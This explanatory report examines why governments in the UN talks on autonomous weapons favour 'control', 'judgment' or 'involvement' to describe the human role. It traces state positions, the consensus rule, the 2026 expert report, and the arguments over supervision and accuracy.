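# Why governments choose "control", "judgment" or "involvement" in rules for autonomous weapons

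## The three words and the talks where they compete

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action once somebody has activated them. Governments have discussed rules for them in Geneva since 2014, and they broadly agree that people must keep some role in their use. They disagree about the word for that role. The dispute fits into one sentence of draft text:

> Human [control / judgment / involvement] is needed to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law.

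Many of the states that want a treaty prefer the word "control". The United States and Israel prefer "judgment", and the United Kingdom uses "involvement" in its own defence policy. The *Rolling text* (2025), the draft before the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) on 18 December 2025, uses a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

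The choice of word could matter a good deal. "Control" suggests that a person can steer or stop the weapon, or at least limit what it does. "Judgment" suggests a decision, which a commander can finish making before launch. "Involvement" leaves open what the person does. A strict duty of control might force a state to redesign or give up weapons that work too fast for an operator to intervene. Singapore's delegate raised the case of air defence in September 2026, in response to a proposal that people keep some hold on a weapon throughout its operation. The delegate argued that incoming threats arrive within seconds and that no human could intervene meaningfully in that time; the exchange is in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A duty of judgment might allow the same weapon, provided that a commander had considered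 its likely effects beforehand. But states contest these readings. Canada, for example, counts steps that people take before an attack as a possible form of control, and on that view the words differ less.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action ("engage" is the military term for attack). UN documents use the term lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. The December 2025 draft describes them as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under this draft, a system still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target in advance or, despite the word "lethal", if its user intends only to destroy objects.

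The experts changed this description before they finished in September 2026, and the test is now what a system can do. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said on the record that neither the purpose of the design nor a system's primary function matters. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, he also explained that if the personnel planning an attack pick out a particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets themselves. If they give the system only a class of target, such as tanks, and the system works out which objects to hit, it is an autonomous weapon.

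A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon so long as its operator, even one a continent away, decides what to hit and when. Software that recommends targets also falls outside the definition, because it does not attack anything itself. Such a program might rank buildings by how likely they are to house a headquarters, leaving an officer to approve or reject each strike. An officer who approves everything in a few seconds raises worries similar to those about autonomous weapons.

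A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to be autonomous, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews points out in an explainer on the talks. Sensors and predefined target characteristics are enough. Whatever the technology, the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where.

A Russian drone strike in July 2026 shows how the definition applies and how hard it can be to establish the facts. The drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to fly towards the area, and its software reportedly chose the object to attack. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), an opinion piece, takes this account from The New York Times, which relied on Ukrainian investigators and on experts who examined the wreckage. They found an Nvidia computer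 chip and no components for remote piloting. The lack of those components is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but weaker evidence that the software chose the building, since a person could in principle have loaded the exact target before launch.

### The rules on attacks

All three words refer back to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, which applies to a weapon whatever technology is inside it. Its duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and "not on machines", in the words of the GGE on LAWS draft, so a commander cannot hand them over to the weapon. This is the main reason even states that oppose a treaty accept some human role. Three IHL rules matter most.

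Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A commander may not send a drone to hunt army lorries along a road if the drone cannot tell them from farmers' lorries.

Proportionality allows some incidental harm to civilians, but it forbids an attack when the harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The law may permit an army to destroy a large ammunition depot even though a civilian watchman lives beside it, but it does not permit an army to bring down a full apartment block to kill one lookout.

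The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians. They must check the target, choose their means and timing with care, and call off the attack if the facts change. For example, a crew ordered to bomb a bridge should wait for market traffic to clear if it can, and hold its fire if a bus drives onto the bridge.

The examples suggest where each word fits best. Weighing a watchman's life against a depot takes judgment, a point the British delegate made in September 2026 by citing Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out the duty of precaution. Holding fire for the bus looks more like control, because somebody must be able to stop the weapon or have limited it beforehand so that the situation cannot arise. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of this law, told the same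 meeting that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of each attack.

However, none of the three rules contains the phrase "human control". In 2025 the United States objected that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of IHL, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The American delegates added that states interpret such terms differently. They wanted the experts to detail existing legal requirements and practical measures for meeting them instead. The dispute over wording is therefore partly about whether a new text would restate the law or add to it.

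### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its detailed rules are in protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Most governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons envision it as a new CCW protocol.

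In 2016 the parties set up the expert group, formally the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS. Its last mandate, from 2023, was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts were to draft the contents of an agreement before anyone had decided whether it would be legally binding. They met for ten days a year in 2024, 2025 and 2026. From the second session of 2024 they worked on the "rolling text", a draft that In den Bosch revised as positions changed.

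Under the consensus rule, a proposal passes only if no party objects. If a hundred delegations want "human control" in a paragraph and one does not, that one can block the phrase without persuading anyone else. Once it announces that it cannot join consensus on the paragraph, the chair has to find other words, drop the paragraph, or close the session without a result. The expert group also worked on the understanding that nothing had reached consensus until everything had, so an objection to a single word threatened all the other paragraphs too. A delegation that waits until the final days has the most leverage, because by then the others stand to lose three years of drafting.

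Austria described something close to this after the September session. In a meeting that the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* covers, its delegate said that a few delegations had brought last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Austria still joined the consensus. Supporters of "control" also have a veto and can refuse a text that contains only "judgment". With vetoes on both sides, it is not surprising that the drafts have ended up with compounds.

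The rule has delayed agreement on wording before. In 2019 Russia and the United States objected to references to human control in the outcome of that year's talks, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*. Two years later forty countries were calling for new law, but the Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years to take stock, could not agree to open negotiations. It agreed instead to ten days of further discussion in 2022, under a mandate to consider proposals. *Killer Robots* (2021), by Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, names Russia, the United States, India and Israel as primarily responsible for the failure to open negotiations. The four governments would no doubt describe their part differently.

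States can take the matter to another forum. In October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument, with 163 states in support. Groups of like-minded countries made the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. But the states with the most advanced weapons can stay away from such efforts. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and the United Kingdom describes the CCW as uniquely suited to the subject. States that want Russia and the United Kingdom in an agreement therefore need a text that neither objects to.

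### The main formulations

Governments seldom use "control", "judgment" or "involvement" on their own. The American phrase comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, and the British one from a Ministry of Defence policy paper on military AI. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought "meaningful human control" into use with a paper on its own government's policy. The expert group produced the two phrases that combine these words.

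| Formulation | Who uses it | Since | Document |
|---|---|---|---|
| "appropriate levels of human judgment" | United States; Israel also speaks of "human judgment" | 2012 | Directive 3000.09 |
| "meaningful human control" | Campaigners, the ICRC and many states that want a treaty | 2013 | Article 36's paper |
| "context-appropriate human involvement" | United Kingdom | 2022 | Ministry of Defence policy on AI |
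| "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The expert group, as a compromise | By 2025 | Rolling text of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS) |
| "control and human judgment" | The expert group, in its final text | 2026 | Report of 4 September 2026 |

The adjectives deserve as much attention as the nouns. "Meaningful", "appropriate" and "context-appropriate" all leave someone to decide how much control or judgment is required, without specifying who.

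The camps are also less tidy than they look in the table. Russia told the other parties in September 2026 that "human control" is an important element in ensuring compliance with the law, and that each state should decide on its forms and methods. It also said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. Austria used nearly the same term at the same meeting to argue for negotiations on a protocol. The United Kingdom now argues in Geneva about the relation between control and judgment, and it supported the final compound, regardless of the term its domestic policy uses for the human role. The word a state uses is therefore, on its own, a poor guide to its position on a treaty.

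### Where the talks stand

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to In den Bosch's summary the following week, the report characterises LAWS, affirms that IHL applies to them, requires control and human judgment, and includes measures on risk and accountability. In the last session, "human judgment and control" had become "control and human judgment". Israel and the United Kingdom welcomed the reversal, and several other states accepted it with some reluctance. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

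The conference met from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the next day. It gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an instrument on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. It left the instrument's legal form open, and the experts are to recommend one in 2028, which could be a binding protocol. Some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which draws on the Swiss broadcaster RTS. RTS named the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement, while Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, attributes the block on formal negotiations to Russia. More than 95 countries had spoken for a treaty during the week, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots.

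Anews reported from Geneva that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and insisted that the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Neither Anews nor Yeni Şafak mentions any new phrase for the human role in the November decision. The experts will have to return to the subject to turn their elements into an instrument.

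Why does a government choose one of these words and resist the others? Does its choice change what its armed forces may build and use, or mainly what other governments and the public hear?

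## Why many states insist on "control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a criticism of a British promise. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 replied a month later with *UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which compared the promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor. It said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and entirely legal if the controlling system could properly assess the principles of IHL. Article 36 added "meaningful" to rule out a loose reading of "human control", under which such an aircraft would qualify because somebody had planned the mission,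 even though nobody had looked at the target.

Article 36 argued that setting some parameters for a weapon's mission, which people will always do, is clearly not enough on its own. It wanted three conditions met in every individual attack. The people planning the attack need adequate information about the target area, why an object has been suggested as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. An operator must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group also insisted on the words "individual attacks". One attack may cover several objects, but in its view control is no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require people to consider the target and its surroundings afresh. In a later briefing on British policy, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount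 to more than pressing a button when prompted by a computer.

Control in this sense does not require a person to steer the weapon. Article 36 discussed anti-missile systems on ships, which fire automatically at whatever matches certain indicators. It noted the argument that operators can use these systems lawfully because they understand the sensors and restrict where and for how long the systems operate. It complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those restrictions had to be.

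### Why the phrase spread

It helped that Article 36 published the paper on 23 April 2013, the day it hosted the London launch of the international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Article 36, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013). It then wrote briefing papers for delegates to the CCW meetings of November 2013 and May 2014. At the May meeting, many states welcomed the idea as a useful basis for discussion, though others thought it needed more work.

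*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives several reasons for the success of "meaningful human control". Governments and the public could use the phrase without technical knowledge and without predicting where robotics was going. It named an aim that most of them might share, keeping some form of control over all weapons. It also left room for ethics, which discussions of technology or law alone tend to push aside. The paper calls "judgment" the "more passive" word by comparison. It concedes that "meaningful" is subjective but doubts that this makes the phrase unworkable, since treaties on the law of war already rely on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering".

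Vagueness probably helped the phrase spread, but it also let people use it for different purposes. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without such control, so the phrase identifies a class of weapons to ban. In Article 36's paper, it is mainly a duty that applies to each attack. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, finds both uses in the original paper and calls the result confusing.

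States have since made the phrase more specific. In submissions to the UN Secretary-General, which he summarised in 2024, they said that people must have enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and must retain the ability to exercise the judgment that IHL requires. They said people must also be able to limit the weapon's tasks and targets, limit the duration, area and scale of its use, change its mission, and interrupt or deactivate it. Zamani objects that this list mixes legal compliance with technical standards and overlooks differences between systems, such as munitions that cannot return once activated.

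By 2026 many of these states had given up the word "meaningful". Sweden and Belgium both reminded the expert group that "human judgment and control" was already a compromise for them. In a statement read on behalf of 39 parties on 31 August, Brazil called human judgment and control "key concepts" of the draft, according to the United Nations transcript. The states that insist on "control" therefore accept "judgment" but deny that it is enough on its own.

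### A judgment that nobody can carry out

The central argument of states that insist on "control" starts from the judgments that distinction, proportionality and precautions already require. A judgment protects a civilian only if it changes what the weapon does. With a rifle it almost always does, because a soldier who decides not to shoot does not pull the trigger. With an autonomous weapon, hours may pass between the decision and the use of force, and the facts can change in the meantime.

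Suppose a commander releases a drone at dawn to hunt armoured vehicles in a valley for six hours. She has good maps and recent reports, and there are no civilians in the valley. At nine o'clock, families fleeing a nearby town start driving through it, and she rightly concludes that the attack has to stop. If the drone cannot receive her order, and nobody limited it to a smaller area or a shorter time, her conclusion does not protect the families.

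Norway gave three reasons for emphasizing human control on 1 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon. First, technology lets people hand more and more tasks to machines, and the word "control" stresses that people should keep a central role in the use of force. Second, it stresses that people must still interpret the law and apply it to the facts. Third, people must be able to apply their judgments to the weapon, by directing and limiting it so that its effects stay in line with what the chain of command intended. A government that prefers "judgment" could accept the second reason as it stands, but "control" adds the demand that people be able to act on their conclusions.

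Norway linked this demand to Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians. Because circumstances change, the duty can require a new assessment after launch. The delegate said that a decision made before activation may be enough in some attacks but not in all. Ireland's own draft paragraph would have required people to retain the capacity to act on their judgment. Ireland similarly argued that a single earlier decision means less the longer a weapon operates by itself.

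Pakistan put the case most sharply in response to a US suggestion that people should give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan's delegate welcomed the idea and thought the two sides were closer than they seemed, but they disagreed about what "giving effect" requires. If it only requires personnel to act with care and diligence, a diligent commander has met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of". The delegate said that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. The commander in the valley, for example, took care but lacked capacity.

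The distinction is sound, but it does not settle how much capacity the law should demand. Finland observed that every weapon has a point of no return, after which no one can abort the attack. A gunner cannot recall an ordinary artillery shell, for example, and nobody thinks shells unlawful for that reason. However, a shell usually lands soon after the gunner's decision and near the place the gunner chose, so the gunner's judgment has little time to become outdated. The capacity argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search a wide area for a long time, and fairly weak against weapons that act at once in a place their users know well.

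### Control over what?

UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that people were dropping "over individual attacks" from the end of Article 36's phrase. This left open whether a person must control the weapon, its critical functions (mainly selecting and attacking targets) or each attack. Supporters of "control" still disagree about this.

Sri Lanka came closest to demanding control over the weapon itself at all times. Its delegate called "indirect" control a legal loophole because it would let machines attack without active real-time supervision. She argued that letting algorithms run without continuous oversight undermines distinction and precaution. But she acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts to compromise.

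The ICRC understands control as control over a weapon's effects. It reads existing law as already requiring users to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do in a particular attack. A naval officer who cannot steer a weapon after launch may still control its effects by confining it to a stretch of sea with no civilian shipping and letting it run for only a few minutes. The ICRC proposes that states prohibit the weapons whose effects are hardest to control and restrict all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. Its June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, includes unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people directly among the weapons to prohibit.

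The ICRC's proposed restriction on targets shows how control over effects might work. It would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks. A farmhouse can also become a lawful target, but only while troops use it or other circumstances make it one. A weapon sent to attack farmhouses might reach one after the soldiers have left. A tank does not become a civilian object in the same way, so the decision to attack it is more likely to still hold when the weapon strikes.

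Governments can agree that control concerns a weapon's effects and still disagree about what it obliges them to do. France's delegate said that commanders must reasonably be able to anticipate those effects, direct them against a specific military objective and limit incidental harm. But France considers that the restrictions depend on the context and are not all necessary every time, whereas the ICRC treats those in the draft as a minimum for every autonomous weapon, although the details may vary.

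China's delegate told the expert group that human control should be the core of the provision and that judgment, though very important, is embedded in people's control over weapons. The delegate did not explain this at length, but the reasoning is presumably that nobody can control a weapon without deciding what it should do, so mentioning judgment separately would be redundant. This is true if control means that a person both decides and acts, but not if it can also mean a technical safeguard that runs without anyone thinking about the case at hand.

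China was less committed to the restrictions that would give "control" a specific meaning. At the same meeting it objected to listing limits on an operation's scale, duration and geographical scope, and preferred to mention only limits on types of target. It would also prohibit outright only weapons that have five traits at once, a test that Gerald Mako calls remarkably narrow in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). In the end China said that it could support "human judgment and control".

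### Why some supporters name judgment first

Several states that care a great deal about control want "judgment" to come before it. Their reasoning opposes the American position, even though this may look like a concession to it.

On the morning of 1 September, according to the United Nations transcript, Egypt argued that the order of "judgment" and "control" in a text matters. It said that judgment establishes whether a use of force would comply with IHL, and control gives that finding effect. If a text names control first, readers may treat control as the starting point and judgment as mere confirmation. A state could then call a weapon compliant because it has the right technical mechanisms, while the human reasoning on which accountability depends becomes an afterthought. Egypt said the experts should admit that more work is needed rather than adopt language emptied of its substance.

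South Africa wanted the text to refer explicitly to both human judgment and human control, in that order. Its delegate said that judgment has to come first for decisions to be informed and responsible, while control remains an essential safeguard for accountability and compliance with the law. The day before, Algeria had read out a statement from the African Group that also said judgment should precede and inform control. Austria added that people may repeat the sequence, judging the situation, setting the control it needs and then judging again.

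These states also care about where the word "human" is placed. In "human judgment and control", "human" appears to modify both nouns, whereas "control and human judgment" does not specify who exercises control. Pakistan warned that the second wording could suggest a machine might control itself. Peru refused any wording with that implication, and Human Rights Watch (2026) strongly recommended linking "human" to both terms.

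The worry has some basis. Finland said that the "onboard intelligence and self-control" of an autonomous weapon could abort an attack, and the United States pointed out that weapons have had automated measures of control for decades. Such measures may protect civilians, for instance if a missile breaks off when it loses its target, but only in situations that their designers or programmers foresaw. Egypt and South Africa therefore want a person's judgment behind them.

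### Does control mean constant supervision?

The main objection is that "control" suggests a person who watches the weapon and can step in at any moment. A duty of constant supervision would remove the autonomy that makes an autonomous weapon useful, and could in effect ban it. Singapore said that constant control seems to contradict the idea of autonomy. Israel admitted that "human judgment and control" can be read in other ways, but argued that joining the two words strongly suggests constant supervision. UNIDIR also noted a practical difficulty in 2014, which is that armed forces may want autonomy most when an enemy has jammed the link to the weapon and no operator can supervise it.

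Richard Moyes of Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control", and the researcher Heather Roff refined it with him. Roff later worried that people took it to mean physical control, a standard that nobody applies to weapons in general. According to Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare*, she feared that states might come to prefer older and more harmful weapons simply because a human pushes the button.

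Most supporters reply that people can control a weapon indirectly, by setting limits for it beforehand, as well as directly, by acting on it while it operates. Switzerland, Sweden, Bulgaria and Stop Killer Robots all accepted that people need not exercise constant direct control. Norway's delegate told Singapore that a requirement to be able to act on one's judgment throughout an operation means that whenever the law calls for a judgment, a person must be able to apply the outcome to the weapon at that moment. The delegate said this does not require intervening throughout the operation. The crew of an air defence system might meet this requirement by restricting the system to fast objects in one sector of the sky and switching it off when a civilian aircraft is due.

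This largely answers the charge that control and autonomy are incompatible. It also brings "control" closer to "judgment", because a commander who sets limits before launch is doing much of what supporters of "judgment" have in mind. Supporters of "control" have tried to prevent the term from being weakened further. Nigeria said that indirect control must not allow nominal or ineffective human involvement. Austria could not accept wording that suggested a single prior authorisation was enough. Switzerland wanted the text to say that a prior assessment is not enough and that armed forces must put the technical and operational measures in place.

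States still disagree about how tight the limits must be, even for a measure as simple as counting attacks. In August 2026, ahead of the final session, the chair suggested deleting a reference to the number of engagements a weapon may carry out by itself. Norway wanted to keep it, because a cap on engagements before someone has to reauthorise the weapon is a practical way to keep the results in line with the original judgment. Egypt considered it one of the few safeguards that anyone could measure and verify. Czechia supported the deletion. Its delegate argued that a weapon facing many incoming threats may need to engage a large number of them very quickly, and that the total is a poor guide to whether the attacks were lawful. A cap probably suits a drone hunting vehicles across a district better than it suits a ship under missile attack.

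## Why the United States and Israel prefer "judgment"

The American wording is slightly older than "meaningful human control". The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, five months before Article 36 published its paper. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps this sentence almost word for word. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. As the online law and policy journal Just Security points out, the difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons therefore depends on who makes the judgment about the target.

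The commander who orders an attack and the operator who runs the weapon must be able to exercise judgment over "the use of force", not over the weapon's movements. A commander who sends a weapon against a convoy, knowing what it will probably hit, is exercising judgment in this sense even if nobody steers the weapon. The weapon must also be designed to make this judgment possible. A separate paragraph requires the people who authorize, direct or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

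The directive supports the phrase with procedures. Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work as anticipated against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the directive exempts some supervised defences against incoming attacks.

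The directive does not ban any particular weapon, the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters when the new version came out (Breaking Defense, 2023). It also does not explain how much judgment is "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities of the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, noted that the Pentagon had again left the term unexplained. The think tank CNAS (2023) observed that changing the phrase would have been very significant because it was a centrepiece of the American position at the UN.

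### The rewrite that Trump ordered in 2026

As of June 2026, the Pentagon had last updated the directive in January 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quoted the phrase about human judgment as current policy at the time. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to raise concerns about a rapid update and ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline fell on 3 September 2026, so the 2023 wording may no longer be the latest. American delegates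 in Geneva were still arguing for "human judgment" two days earlier.

The phrase can still apply after a large change in practice. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which now covers future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. In the month Bloomberg reported this, the Pentagon's chief AI officer promised that new targeting tools would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". Both statements could be true, because a person can exercise judgment by monitoring. But the phrase is then a weaker assurance than the Pentagon's public statement, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop".

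### What the commander intended

The case for "judgment" is better than the directive's one sentence would suggest. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the expert group, sets it out at length. It argues that the key issue is whether a weapon helps to carry out the intentions of the people who use it. The law of war binds those people. If they intend to attack only lawful targets and to limit harm to civilians, a weapon that does what they intend helps them to comply. (It is of no help if they intend something unlawful, which is why the directive requires compliance with the law separately.)

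On this view, the aim is to prevent "unintended engagements". The directive defines these as uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable levels of collateral damage. An accidental attack on civilians or friendly troops would count, and so could an attack on the right target at the wrong time. The working paper gives the example of a ceasefire agreed after a commander has authorized an attack but before the weapon strikes. American policy therefore allowed early on for the possibility that a commander's judgment could become outdated before the strike.

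The paper then separates judgment from control with two examples. In the first, an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little or no judgment, reflexively pressing a button to approve each strike the system recommends. The second is a safety system on American military aircraft that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then returns them to the pilot. The pilot has less control for a few seconds, but the aircraft avoids a crash, as the pilot wants.

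The button example is a good objection to a crude requirement of control, but a weak one to Article 36's idea of "meaningful" control, which already excluded pressing a button when a computer prompts it. The example does explain why the American delegation wanted a word for the mental part of the task. A state could satisfy a rule that required only switches and radio links with an operator who never thinks about the target.

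According to the working paper, people can exercise judgment over a weapon that selects its own targets by setting limits that make its choices lawful. They might confine it to an enemy headquarters complex, where the whole area is a military objective, much as artillery may fire at an area. Or they might program it to attack only sources of a radar signal that civilian objects do not emit. In either case, the commander has already done the legal reasoning, so the weapon does not have to. The United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) includes, among the uses of autonomous functions, attacks on specific targets that the commander did not know of when activating the weapon. The commander intends something like "destroy any enemy radar in this sector", without specifying which one.

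The word "appropriate" allows the amount of judgment to vary. The 2018 paper says the right amount can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon, since computers may perform some functions better and people should perform others. The paper also cites this variation in arguing against fixed international standards, which new technology might soon make obsolete. It proposes instead that each state review its weapons before developing and fielding them.

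### When manual control makes an attack less accurate

The most concrete American argument is that a weapon with more autonomy can carry out a person's intention more accurately. Consider a soldier who steers an anti-tank missile by joystick towards an armoured vehicle 1,500 metres away, with a house five metres to one side of it. For small errors, the sideways miss is roughly the distance multiplied by the error in the angle, measured in radians. If the soldier's aim is off by a fifth of a degree, or about 0.0035 radians, the missile lands

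1,500 m × 0.0035 ≈ 5 m

to the side, and it may hit the house. Now suppose the soldier has a missile that homes in on its target. The soldier marks the vehicle in the sight and fires, and the missile's sensor tracks the vehicle and corrects the flight path. The soldier steers less, but the missile is more likely to hit the vehicle and spare the house. A rule that always preferred manual control would favour the worse weapon.

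The United States made this point in 2018 using the example of Hellfire and Javelin missiles, which home in on targets that operators have identified. It concluded that such weapons had increased states' control over force. Earlier that year, in a paper that the United Nations (2018) circulated for the expert group, it had insisted that the discussion consider how the technology could better protect civilians. The United States (2019) later listed other possible benefits, such as easier investigation of incidents and automatic records of unexploded munitions.

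However, the homing missile can correct a soldier's aim but not a mistaken choice of target. If the soldier has taken a tractor for an armoured vehicle, the missile will still hit the tractor. And because the soldier chose the target, the missile is not an autonomous weapon under the expert group's definition. Its record shows that machines can be better than people at hitting a chosen object, but not that they are better at choosing one. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, Heather Roff, who helped to develop "meaningful human control", dismisses the comparison. She calls the claim that autonomous weapons will be at least as accurate as existing precision munitions a red herring, because a weapon's precision is no indication of its autonomy.

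Two other weapons in the 2018 paper, the HARM missile and the SMArt 155 artillery shell, are closer to the disputed cases. They are programmed to detect categories of target and guide themselves to what they find. The HARM missile homes in on radar signals, which few civilian objects produce. This is good evidence that people can safely delegate the choice of a target when the target has a distinctive signature and the area is suitable, but weak evidence about a weapon that must tell fighters from civilians in a town. Accuracy is therefore a sufficient reason to reject a general preference for manual control, but it doesn't determine how much target selection people should delegate.

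### The objection to joining the words

By 2025 the United States faced a draft that contained both "judgment" and "control", and it still objected. According to Varella's *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (2025), at an online meeting on 28 May the American delegation, which complained that states read "human control" differently, also opposed combining the terms "in a single package". It argued that treating two contested ideas as one standard leaves more room for interpretation. It acknowledged that control of a weapon is one measure for complying with IHL, but not the only one.

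States at that meeting did interpret "control" differently. South Africa tied control to direct operation of the weapon, with human oversight throughout the targeting process. Australia counted testing, design and preset parameters as control, and did not think control at the moment of attack was always necessary. Germany said that human control already includes an element of judgment. A commander who launches a well-tested weapon within strict limits and then leaves it alone would have exercised control as Australia understood it, but probably not as South Africa did.

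Supporters of the compound phrase had a fair answer to this objection. Brazil said that if delegations understood the terms differently, they should clarify them. Article 36 described the phrase as shorthand for more specific duties, which the draft then listed. South Korea shared the American worry but suggested a footnote or a one-page explanation. The American delegation replied that shorthand would only cause confusion.

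"Appropriate levels of human judgment" is open to the same complaint, and in 2018 the United States presented the flexibility of "appropriate" as an advantage. The best defence against the charge of a double standard is that the United States did not ask for an international standard of judgment either. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said in September 2026 that neither control nor judgment should be a legal rule or standard. On this account, the words describe how people carry out existing rules, and whether a compound term would create a new rule is a separate legal dispute. The flexibility of "appropriate" is less of a problem in a ministry's own policy, where senior officials can settle doubtful cases. Other governments have no such procedure for settling what the United States means by the word.

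Israel's more specific objection was that joining the two words encourages people to expect ongoing control of a weapon in operation. According to the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 1 September 2026, Israel wanted to leave room for judgment through the system's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. None of these requires a person to supervise the weapon continuously.

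The risk of misreading does not fully explain Israel's position. Ireland's draft said explicitly that control and human judgment did "not imply constant direct human control", but Israel still had serious concerns about it. The chair proposed wording that allowed indirect control "provided" that people determined, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that the use would comply with IHL. Israel objected to this too, because it thought the wording might require a human determination for each use. It wanted the paragraph to focus on the legal outcome, not on how people reach it, so its version dropped the determination and required only that the use of the weapon comply with IHL.

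This position is awkward for a state that prefers the word "judgment", because proportionality concerns the harm that an attacker expects, and somebody has to form that expectation before the outcome occurs. An emphasis on outcomes does have some merit, since following the right steps does not in itself make civilians safer. The American position was more careful about the need for judgment. The United States also rejected a specific determination of legal compliance, saying that existing law did not require one and that making one was not always possible in practice. But it accepted that people must judge in good faith what the rules require and act on those judgments.

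### When the facts change after launch

Critics answer that judgment loses its value as time passes, which is why Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgment throughout an operation. Ireland claimed that existing state practice already meets this standard. Varella reports that Human Rights Watch had made a stricter demand at the 2025 consultation. It said that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, rather than long before it, because they have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage as the situation changes.

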